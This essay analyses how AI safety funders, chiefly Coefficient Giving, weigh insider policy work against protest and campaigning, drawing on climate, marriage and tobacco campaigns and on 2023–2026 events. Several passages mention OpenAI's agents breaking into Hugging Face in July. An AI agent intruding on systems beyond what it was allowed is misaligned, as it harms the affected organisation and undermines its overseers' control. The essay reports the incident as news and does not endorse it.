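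Hewlett's president, Larry Kramer, later said that ClimateWorks was no longer trying to be "the 800-pound gorilla in the field", according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022) still called it the most influential voice in climate philanthropy since its founding, with $1.3 billion in grants behind it.

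### Same-sex marriage

The Civil Marriage Collaborative, a group of foundations that pooled some grants and aligned others, operated from 2004 to 2015. By its own count, its members spent $153 million in those 11 years, or about $14 million a year. They included the Evelyn and Walter Haas Jr. Fund and the Gill Foundation, which the software entrepreneur Tim Gill set up.

Advocates drew up the plan for the same-sex marriage campaign themselves. In 2004, voters in 13 states approved constitutional bans on same-sex marriage. The following year, leaders of the main gay rights organizations agreed on a paper called *Winning Marriage*. They assumed that the Supreme Court would not legalize same-sex marriage nationwide until a good number of states had accepted it. Within 15 to 20 years, they aimed to have ten states with full marriage rights, ten with civil unions, ten with weaker protections,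 and twenty where public opinion had at least begun to move.

The funders coordinated the strategy but supported several tactics. Lawyers brought cases in carefully chosen state courts, lobbyists worked on state legislatures, and canvassers knocked on doors. The campaign also learned from repeated losses. In November 2008 Californians passed Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage, although opponents of the measure spent more than $40 million. Researchers then tested messages and found that talking about love and commitment persuaded undecided voters better than talking about rights and benefits. In November 2012 the campaign won all four of its state ballot measures.

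The best-known dissenters were the lawyers Theodore Olson and David Boies, who had argued against each other in the case that settled the 2000 presidential election. In May 2009 they challenged Proposition 8 in federal court. The leading gay rights and legal groups had advised couples not to sue, because a defeat at the Supreme Court could set a precedent for many years. The worry was reasonable, since the Court upheld laws against gay sex in 1986 and didn't overrule that decision for 17 years. The established funders couldn't stop Olson and Boies, because the two had the support of a new foundation that raised much of its money in Hollywood. The political consultant Chad Griffin had helped to start it.

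This was close to a textbook case of the unilateralist's curse, since any couple with a willing lawyer could start a lawsuit whose failure would hurt everyone. The Proposition 8 lawsuit didn't end in that kind of failure. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Proposition 8's defenders had no right to appeal, which ended California's ban on same-sex marriage and left the national question open. On the same day it struck down part of the federal law against recognizing same-sex marriages, in a case that a private lawyer, Roberta Kaplan, had taken on for Edith Windsor, a widow. Federal judges relied on that ruling to strike down one state ban after another, and in June 2015 the Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide by a 5–4 vote.

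Both sides can claim credit for the result, since the state campaigns had made same-sex marriage familiar by the time the judges ruled, and the independent lawyers brought at least one of the decisive cases. But perhaps neither deserves most of the credit. According to Gallup, support for same-sex marriage rose from 42% in 2004 to 60% in 2015, and younger Americans were already much more supportive than older ones. The one-vote margin also depended on which presidents had appointed the justices, which no foundation controlled.

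### Tobacco and the national settlement

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the largest American foundation devoted to health, spent roughly $700 million on reducing tobacco use in the two decades after 1991. It paid for research, help for people trying to quit, and coalitions in many states. In 1996 it was the main founding funder of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, a Washington group now called the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

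In the spring of 1997 Matthew Myers, a senior lawyer at the new group, joined confidential talks between the cigarette companies and state attorneys general who were suing them. The resulting deal, which needed an act of Congress, would have made the companies pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and accept some regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. In return, they would have gained protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past misconduct.

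Many anti-smoking activists had not known about the talks and thought that nobody had authorized Myers to speak for them. The movement split into two coalitions, one of which included Myers's group and the American Cancer Society and wanted to improve the deal and pass it. The other, which included the American Lung Association and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, rejected any legal protection for the companies. These opponents didn't need the foundation's permission, because they had their own members and donors. Minnesota also stayed out of the deal and took the companies to trial. The state settled in May 1998 for about $6 billion and forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents.

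Senator John McCain's bill to carry out a tougher version of the settlement failed in June 1998, after the companies turned against it and spent about $40 million on advertising. That November they reached a narrower agreement with 46 states, worth about $206 billion over 25 years. It gave the Food and Drug Administration no new authority. Congress granted that authority in 2009, in a law that Myers's group had championed and that Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported.

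In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a veteran of the movement, treats the collapse as a lost opportunity. He faults Myers for negotiating without first securing his allies' consent, and he faults opponents who treated compromise as betrayal. On his account, the movement could have had federal regulation about a decade earlier.

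The opponents can reasonably reply that nobody knows whether Congress would have passed the original deal even if every health group had backed it, and that the state agreement achieved a lot without it. The companies raised cigarette prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed the state agreement, and smoking among high school students fell by almost half over the next decade. The Minnesota documents also became a major resource for later lawsuits and research. If a central funder had been able to silence the dissenters, it might have won regulation sooner but never obtained the documents.

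### What coordination gained and cost

Coordination worked best in the marriage campaign, partly because each state could be won separately. After a loss in California, campaigners could still try Maine and Washington and apply what they had learned. The climate funders relied on one federal bill and learned little until it failed. The marriage groups also wrote their own plan, whereas consultants wrote the climate plan for the foundations, and one group negotiated the tobacco deal before most of its allies knew about it. People who help choose a strategy are less likely to fight it in public, though some still do, as the Proposition 8 lawsuit shows.

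A shared plan also let funders pay for work that small donors acting separately would have struggled to fund, such as several years of message research or organizations in many states at once. The Energy Foundation's grantees saved time because they could apply to one funder instead of several.

Sharing one strategy caused problems when the strategy was wrong or allies didn't accept it. Climate funders had little organizing to rely on in the summer of 2009, when protests began and the bill's supporters hastily put together a public campaign. In tobacco, the foundation's money helped make one organization prominent enough for the companies to negotiate with, but it couldn't make other groups accept the terms that organization had agreed to.

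Dissenters with independent money had a mixed record. Minnesota gained something that the negotiators would have given up, Olson and Boies took a serious risk that turned out well, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had no decisive effect on the climate bill. Because none of them depended on the funder whose strategy they rejected, these campaigns can't show what happens when a funder is so dominant that dissenters have no other source of money.

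Three cases are also too few to measure the effect of coordination. One win, one loss and one split are about what chance might produce if coordination had no effect. The cases are also famous, and a fair sample would include coordinated campaigns that quietly faded and uncoordinated ones that won. Some of the evidence comes from interested parties. The marriage funders counted their own spending, and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which was not among the nine climate funders, paid for Nisbet's study of them.

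### How AI safety differs

AI safety depends far more on one funder than any of these movements did. The Energy Foundation, the largest of the 19 climate funders in Nisbet's later study, gave 17% of the money, while Coefficient gave about 72% of the money from the main AI safety funders in 2025. If a few climate foundations could narrow the strategy of groups that relied on them for 15% of their revenue, Coefficient can probably have a much larger effect on groups that could not exist without it.

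Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace another difference to the field's origins. AI safety grew out of small circles of researchers and philosophers who treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem, whereas animal and climate campaigners presented theirs as social problems early on. A technical problem gives ordinary people little to do. Campos and Schiff conclude that AI safety lacks the public support that leads people to protest, vote on an issue or write to their representatives. They also conclude that relying on a few rich donors leaves the field vulnerable when those donors run into trouble, as it was when Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune collapsed in 2022.

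This part of their account is dated. Polls now find large majorities in favor of AI safeguards, and there are campaign groups that barely existed when they wrote it. But support in polls doesn't amount to an organization. The climate funders could have paid the Sierra Club, which already had members and local chapters, to organize voters. A funder that wanted the same for AI safety would first have to help build such a group.

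A bigger difference is that AI safety has close ties to the companies that would be regulated. Cigarette companies and health groups had been enemies for decades, which is why Myers's talks caused such a shock. In AI safety, leading researchers founded or joined the companies, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Campos and Schiff suggest that such ties may make the field's core organizations reluctant to fund anything the companies would consider too hostile. They also see some benefit in the ties, since the heads of the leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The climate coalition had business partners too, but their signatures on a set of principles did not win votes in the Senate in 2010.

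Campos and Schiff also argue that AI safety funders get less feedback. Environmentalists can measure emissions or water quality, and marriage campaigners could count the states they had won. AI safety funders can't learn from an extinction after it happens, and if no catastrophe happens, nobody will know which grants prevented it. They therefore rely on indirect signs, which they interpret according to the strategy they already believe in. This makes a single strategy riskier, because the funder may not notice that it is failing.

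AI safety also has less time. The marriage plan allowed 15 to 20 years, and the tobacco movement could wait 11 years for another chance at federal regulation because the product hardly changed. Campos and Schiff warn that a technical breakthrough can make an AI safety strategy obsolete soon after donors commit to it. State laws could still serve as separate steps, as they did for marriage, but AI safety may not have 11 years for trial and error.

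Campos and Schiff recommend learning from Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner who won changes from large companies with very little money. He threatened companies such as Revlon with hostile advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly with their staff, and he kept up the pressure until they made the changes he wanted. Combining insider and outsider tactics worked partly because Spira controlled both and could call off a demonstration when a company gave way. A funder that pays one group to negotiate and another to protest lacks that control. If the two groups want different things, it may end up funding both sides of a dispute like the one over the tobacco settlement.

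## What AI safety campaigns show about tactics

Spira could combine pressure with negotiation because he controlled both. Nobody in AI safety controls both, and some people in the field would prefer that everyone take the same line. Insiders worry that officials and companies will stop trusting them if their movement, or their funder, also supports protests. Political strategists worry that legislators who hear several messages will act on none of them. The campaigns of 2023 to 2026 provide some evidence on both worries, although news outside campaigners' control caused much of what happened in those years.

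### How long insider gains have lasted

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient recommends grants for AI governance and policy, attributes most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples include AI companies' safety policies, the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and export controls on chips. He also calls the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He encourages people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to make that case loudly and repeatedly, but he expects public argument to be a small part of the necessary work.

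Several of these gains have since shrunk. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress had still not authorized the center a year later, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts among the insiders' results. In December 2025, he agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to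 approved customers in China.

The European gains have held up better. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but the code that Muehlhauser mentioned falls under a different part of the act, on general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute was still testing frontier models in September 2026.

Most of the losses were concessions that a single company or administration could withdraw. Laws are harder to undo. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. A funder that wants lasting results from insider work therefore has reason to prefer legislation to voluntary policies.

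Insiders can reply that campaigners have no comparable list of gains. PauseAI has asked for a pause in frontier AI development since 2023, and no government has adopted one.

How a funder should divide its money depends partly on how long each side's gains last. In the square-root example, where insider work has a 0.6 chance of being the tactic that works, the best split is 69% for insiders and 31% for outsiders. If half of what insiders win is later undone but outsiders keep everything they win, the best split becomes 36% for insiders and 64% for outsiders. If both sides lose half, the original split is best again. Campaigners have won so little on AI that nobody can say how long their gains would last.

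### Who has lost access

If protests reduced insiders' access, some policy group should have lost meetings, contracts or staff placements because of one, but documented cases are hard to find. In the nearest case, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman told Transformer, for *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that he regretted the language. The center was protecting its reputation, and there is no sign that officials or companies had begun to avoid it.

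Association with the funder has caused trouble too. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The story had nothing to do with protest. It interested reporters because a rich donor had paid for quiet influence, which is how insider work looks to people who distrust it. The program survived. After the 2024 election, Muehlhauser still named Horizon fellows among the grantees who regularly worked with Republicans, and he expected them to do more of it. He has an interest in saying so, but the fellows evidently still had access.

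Lawful campaigners have suffered from other people's violence. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but it and Stop AI still faced questions about their responsibility, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, a scholar of anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. The damage to PauseAI doesn't seem to have lasted, since its sign-ups multiplied that August and September.

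At least one prominent protester has kept his access to lawmakers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 whose organizers wanted AI companies to commit to a conditional pause. In September he had planned to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but by his account about six came through, "frantically asking a bunch of questions".

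These cases can't settle the matter, because officials who stop returning calls rarely explain why. They also involve legislators, who expect to meet campaigners, whereas AI companies can choose whom they admit, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. Coefficient could get better evidence cheaply by asking its policy and research grantees, in confidence, whether anyone has raised the protests with them.

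### Attacks on the funding network

In the autumn of 2026, The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, accused effective altruists of planning the public alarm over AI. Its evidence is a set of links through grants, former jobs, forum accounts and personal relationships. For example, it lists Coefficient among Redwood's largest donors and notes that one investigator of the Hugging Face breach used to work at Coefficient. Much of its case concerns Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online.

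None of this shows that anyone directed the response. People who expect attention often arrange an interview in advance, and people in a small field tend to have worked together. The article also makes a basic error in saying that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded.

The article is still a good example of the attacks that a visible funding network attracts. Its targets were research groups, policy nonprofits and the people who wrote an employees' open letter. It didn't mention any protest groups, so Coefficient could not have avoided it by refusing to fund protests. Having several donors didn't help either, because the writers treated Coefficient, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures as parts of one network. A grant for a blockade would probably have made the article more damaging.

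### The fight over the Great American AI Act

The clearest test of the case for a single message came in Congress. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal basis and $300 million over three years. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though not how people use them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the audits and the limits on states would both have expired after three years unless Congress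 renewed them.

Safety groups, unions and consumer advocates opposed the limits on states. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson, president of the safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calling the restrictions on states "a generational mistake". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". ARI later ran advertisements against Trahan.

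In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht, who says he liked the draft, used this episode to argue that AI safety needs a wider mix of political groups. On his account, the safety groups had made two bets. They wanted to stop a premature deal because they thought rising public concern would bring a better one later. They had also joined a very broad alliance to defeat the moratorium on state laws, and the child safety groups, unions and populists in that alliance would never trade away state powers for rules on frontier AI.

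Leicht thinks both choices were reasonable but damaging. He doubts the draft would ever have passed, but he worries that legislators who might accept a hard compromise to make AI safer have seen what happened to Trahan and may now avoid the subject. He also complains that the advertisements barely touched on AI safety. He says they covered civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

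Whether the groups were right to oppose the draft depends on the alternative. Suppose passing it would have ruled out, for years, a stronger law worth twice as much. Opposing the draft was the better choice only if the groups thought they had more than an even chance of getting the stronger law. The draft's chance of passing doesn't change that threshold, but if that chance was small, the choice mattered little.

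Events since June have made the bet look better. Public concern about AI rose sharply, and Democrats will lead Congress from January 2027, according to Africanews' *US* (2026). Any bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign it. The groups deserve only part of the credit, because they couldn't have known in June that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face in July.

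The dispute was more about what to ask for than about tactics. ARI used an insider tactic, statements to lawmakers, and an outsider tactic, advertising, against the same provision. A funder could pay for lobbying, advertising and marches and still have all of them depend on one judgment about state laws. Two lobbying groups with different positions on the draft would have given the field a better hedge than a lobbyist and a march that agreed.

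### The case for consolidation

Leicht also sets out the other side's argument for one political action committee and one strategy, aimed where pressure can work. On this view, Democrats will lead any effort to regulate technology, and no Democrat can get elected or build a majority against unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. The other side concludes that safety donors should join the existing alliance or spend their money on bednets instead.

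The Senate's 99–1 vote is evidence for this argument. A dozen safety groups with different positions might not have persuaded unions and right-wing populists to work together. A shared position also makes threats more credible, because a legislator can't escape criticism by finding a friendlier safety group.

However, a message that everyone in the alliance can repeat may leave out the reason a safety funder paid for it. Existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 Seismic poll, according to Transformer. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, concludes that safety advocates must ally with people who care about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, or Congress will leave out their concerns. Leicht fears that such an alliance will drop extinction risk to keep its other members happy. His description of the advertisements against Trahan supports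 this fear.

Leicht's main argument against consolidation is that political spending has diminishing returns. The money first has to get a candidate to care about AI safety and find a way to talk about it, which he thinks any well-funded group can do with a few politicians. After that, it goes toward winning elections, where opponents also spend and each extra dollar achieves little. So it is better to gain some support in many political camps than to keep spending in one. This argument has the same logic as the square-root example, and it fails if legislators fear a group only once it has a certain amount of money.

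Leicht also expects different political camps to need different messengers. A Republican who wants to hear about AI risk may avoid a donor from the Democratic establishment, and a left-wing populist may avoid anyone with ties to AI companies.

PauseAI's leaders defend a single message, but only for their own organization. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can't rally behind a hedged set of policies and needs one clear demand. They also adopt the activist Bill Moyer's idea that movements stall unless different groups fill different roles. In their version, ControlAI and MIRI brief officials and draft policy, PauseAI organizes ordinary citizens, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda. If they are right, a funder can ask each grantee for a consistent message without requiring the same message from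 all of them.

### New York's 12th district

Leicht's other example is the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a network of political committees that supports AI safeguards, backed Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future, a rival network whose backers include venture capitalists and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, spent heavily to defeat him. According to Leicht, supporters spent $19 million on Bores's behalf, but he lost to the favorite, Micah Lasher.

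Leicht thinks this kind of concentrated spending creates its own opposition. When a few similar groups hold all the safety money, opponents have an obvious target and can raise funds against it. Each side also has to fight wherever the other does, because a win would let the other side claim that voters agree with it. Leicht says the fight has scared candidates away from AI policy and led congressional leaders to advise members against taking a stand. Early donors were also unhappy.

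One race is weak evidence for Leicht's claim. Lasher was the favorite from the start, and an underdog can lose for many reasons. Political operatives also defend the spending as a deterrent. If nobody had opposed Leading the Future, other candidates might have concluded that supporting AI safeguards would end their careers, just as candidates learned to fear Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee. A funder would have to compare several races, including some in which safety spending was unopposed, to test the claim.

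More groups would also bring back the unilateralist's curse, since any one of them could run advertisements like those against Trahan. Leicht accepts that competing safety groups will do each other some harm. He says he would rather see them fight each other in Congress than agree strongly on beliefs they hold weakly. This is reasonable while the field doesn't know which law it wants, but would be much less reasonable in the last week before a close vote.

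American charities can't spend money on candidates, so Coefficient's charitable money could not have helped Bores. Leicht asks established funders to find founders, pay for early polling and start new groups before money from AI companies' IPOs arrives. He warns that the best political operatives will listen to a funder about policy but won't take its orders on tactics. A funder that wants varied tactics therefore has to fund decisions its own staff would not have made.

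Leicht wants many political committees and messages, but he has argued against a popular movement, partly because it would expose reasonable groups to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Still, in *The Flood* he tells donors who believe in groups calling for a pause to fund them. Advocates of protest can't fairly claim him as an ally, but his reasons for diversifying don't obviously apply only to electoral campaigns.

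### Separating campaigns from events

PauseAI, an outsider group, recruited volunteers much faster in the summer and autumn of 2026, but its growth followed major news events. Sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face breach and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted. If about 50 a week was the normal rate, more than nine-tenths of the 681 signed up because of the news or PauseAI's use of it. PauseAI's protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week may have brought in some of the volunteers, but the protests were themselves a response to the news.

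The crowds in San Francisco did not grow with the sign-ups. Nearly 200 people marched there in March and about 400 on 11 July, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). Both marches took place before anyone outside the companies knew about the breach. On 17 September, about a week after Coxon resigned, only dozens marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The July march was on a Saturday and the September one on a Thursday, which may explain some of the difference. In London, more than 300 people marched in February and hundreds marched in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Signing up takes only a minute, and many of the new volunteers may never do anything else.

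Members of Congress responded to the same events. According to an observer's account relayed by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the safety side, one senator at a Senate hearing on rogue AI asked whether to make recursive self-improvement illegal. The witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test AI models, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later spoke at the Stop RSI rally. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, although it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

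Campaigning had still done some of the preparation. According to Mowshowitz, Representative Greg Casar came to worry about extinction by reading Soares's book, before the breach gave him a reason to act. METR and Apollo could testify because funders had supported them for years when few senators were interested. The hearings needed people from both public persuasion, such as the book, and insider work, such as the model testing.

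The heads of the AI companies also changed their positions. Since at least March, the group Stop the AI Race had wanted chief executives to commit to pausing if their rivals did. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate on the pace of development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea. The marchers probably deserve little credit. They had pressed their demand for months without success, and the executives acted within two months of the breach, after 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. The marches may have made the idea more familiar, but the employees had more leverage.

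PauseAI's leaders make the more modest claim that the capacity to turn a sudden opening into political change has to exist before the opening comes. The record fits this. Somebody frightened by Coxon's warning could join PauseAI that evening because people had spent the previous three years building it. They did it with less than $600,000, or about 0.15% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. The safety side's losing campaign in New York cost more than thirty times as much as building PauseAI. PauseAI's leaders say they had money only until October 2026, so one of the few organizations able to receive the new volunteers might have run out of funds within weeks of their arrival.

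Croatia offers a little evidence of what happens without organizers. The same news arrived there, and Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* reported that nobody had yet organized a protest against AI. Croatia differs from Britain in many other ways, so this is at best consistent with PauseAI's claim.

Da Rui and Fournes also describe a conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February, where an MEP, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Politicians often say this to avoid a commitment. But if she meant it, more briefings alone would not have made her act, and the insiders who brief politicians like her have reason to want someone organizing their voters.

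The new volunteers arrived during a dispute between PauseAI Global, which Fournes runs, and PauseAI US. The two had recently "split acrimoniously", according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which takes Global's side. Its author told Americans to ask Global about its plans for the United States, put up with the American group's faults, or join Stop the AI Race. The two organizations share a name and a central demand, but that didn't keep them together. A funder that wanted to back a single outsider group with a single message would have had to choose between them during the movement's busiest months so far.

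### Direct action without a large funder

Pull the Plug, a British group that began around the start of 2026, shows that direct action needs little money. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* names its founders as Frieda Lurken, who helped start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies should develop AI. The group has about 300 members and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry.

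That autumn, three of the group's members got into a London hotel and disrupted a dinner where a senior Nvidia executive was due to speak. Earlier, another member had stood on a chair at an AI conference and given a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram. If Coefficient wanted to discourage this work, it would have to persuade the group's donor, whose name it may not know.

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug jointly organized the London march in February. By the autumn Fournes was calling direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicting that companies would use it to turn the public against the whole movement. The French experiments on extreme protest give his view some support, but he also has an interest in saying so, because PauseAI protests in public and could easily lose supporters to a bolder group or be blamed for its actions. On 19 November, when Stop AI blocked Anthropic's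 entrance after the lawful Stop RSI rally, KTVU covered both in one story, though it told viewers which group the police had arrested.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cites a British climate campaign as an example in favor of disruption. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021, and the public disliked it. Her organization credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and says that moderate groups then won real policy changes. Stopping the development of advanced AI is a much larger demand, which a government could not meet just by providing funding, as it could with home insulation.

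Disruptive protesters have also begun to face harsher consequences. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and was probably the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action.

Hunger strikes have drawn attention without swaying the companies they targeted. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a 30-day strike outside Anthropic. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, followed with one outside Google DeepMind in London. The press covered both, but UnHerd reports that neither company responded. Trazzi later organized the Stop the AI Race marches, which drew hundreds of people, so his strike may have mattered more for what he did next than for its effect on DeepMind.

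On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender reached the tenth day of his own hunger strike outside Anthropic, which a second striker had joined in its first days. He wants the company to stop using AI to improve its AI, to spend its money on lobbying for a treaty, and to warn its users about its product. Reichstadter's experience suggests that Anthropic won't agree. But Callender is also urging Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom and request a legislative session on recursive self-improvement. If the governor's office counted those calls, the total would give a funder a better measure of what a hunger strike achieves than the number of articles about it.

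## How the funder decides, and schemes that spread the decision

Grantmakers at Coefficient have to decide whether a campaign group's sign-ups and signatures are worth paying for. Critics say taste drives these decisions and the funder then presents it as strategy. On their account, grantmakers who trained as researchers are comfortable with researchers and uneasy with campaigners, and they mistake that feeling for a view about what works. A grantmaker acting on taste rather than judgment would find new reasons to refuse campaigns even if campaigns kept succeeding.

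### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The critics' main example is the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI laws, including licenses for the most powerful models. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years on about $2 million, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund declined to fund it, and it had run out of money and stopped work by June 2025.

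Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, blames the backgrounds of the people who make the grants. By his count, the big AI safety funders' teams have four people with academic backgrounds for every one who has worked in political advocacy. He also looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five funders and found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which summarizes his seven posts on the subject, he argues that this is partly why the field has a long list of good policy ideas and nobody to promote them. Someone who has written papers for years can tell a good paper from a bad one, but may not know what good lobbying looks like.

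The count can't show whether employing researchers led these funders to favor research, because a funder that already favored research would hire researchers. Green-Lowe also did the count himself after these funders had rejected him, although he sent them a draft to correct. Since then, Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. He knows politics well, but he co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy was already funding, so he isn't much of an outsider.

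Green-Lowe's second complaint is that the funders have no scoring rules. He used to help run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants knew in advance that a rehousing program could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to 3 for getting its clients health insurance. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them "holistically". In its rejection email, it praised CAIP's policy thinking, doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and gave no scores. Longview's email gave no reason except that it had better uses for its donors' money.

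Doubts about a lobbying group's political skill are a normal reason not to fund it, and Tristan Williams, a former CAIP employee, gives them some support. He writes that CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding team members after disagreements about direction. People familiar with the funders told him that these problems mattered more than any bias against advocacy, and he came to give the problems more weight. He also says nobody he consulted thought CAIP had done harm on balance.

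Distaste for protest can't explain this case, because CAIP mostly held meetings, an insider tactic. If taste mattered, it was a preference for research over lobbying. Tax law also mattered. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may lobby without limit but whose donors get no tax deduction. Open Philanthropy said it set an especially high bar for such groups because money for them was scarce. It had still funded at least one. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that ARI, which later advertised against Representative Trahan, received large Open Philanthropy grants for both its lobbying and its charitable work.

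Williams estimates that advocacy gets less than 3% of AI safety money. On the square-root curve used earlier, a 97 to 3 split is best if the funder thinks advocacy has about a 15% chance of being the approach that works. Coefficient might have good reasons for an estimate like that. If it published its estimate, critics could dispute it instead of guessing at Coefficient's motives.

### Respectability

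ControlAI has a different complaint. Transformer found that the group's explanation of its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, includes more than 500 words criticizing Open Philanthropy. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026), who originated the plan, argues that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, but that policy organizations act as if the difficulty were persuading people and so worry about looking respectable.

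If Alfour is right, a funder gains little by preferring groups with a cautious tone. British MPs and Lords have signed ControlAI's statement, which is evidence that some politicians don't mind blunt claims. But politicians risk very little by signing a statement, and Alfour is defending a plan he designed.

While CAIP was still operating, an Open Philanthropy staff member gave their personal views in a forum discussion. They called the organization's strategy "pretty bullish" on communications and advocacy, and said it had taken time to hire people who understood the work. They thought CAIP was doing good work so far and that raising awareness of catastrophic risk seemed very good. They were unsure about PauseAI, because calling for a pause might put off the experts officials listen to, and because activists sometimes overstate their claims.

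Evidence could change most of these reasons. For example, a survey of machine learning researchers could show whether calls for a pause put them off. The same person also thought that advocates should try not to make enemies, other things being equal. That view is harder to test, and a grantmaker who applied it strictly would reject nearly every disruptive group before looking at its results.

### Good Ventures and the shortage of proposals

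Some of the preferences belong to the donors. Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-center AI policy work to several funders. When a reader pointed out that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was one of them, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than critics had claimed.

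Donors are entitled to such preferences, but this one affected strategy, whatever its motive, because Republicans were about to control the White House and both houses of Congress. People deciding whether to start a conservative AI group needed to know about it, and they learned of it only because a reader asked.

Muehlhauser replied that millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, were available, but that his team had looked for right-of-center projects for years and found only a few that met its standard. A critic answered that the team rarely met the people who could do this work, partly because of its earlier choices. Both could be right. A dominant funder can cause the shortage of proposals it observes, because few people will spend a year building an organization they expect it to refuse.

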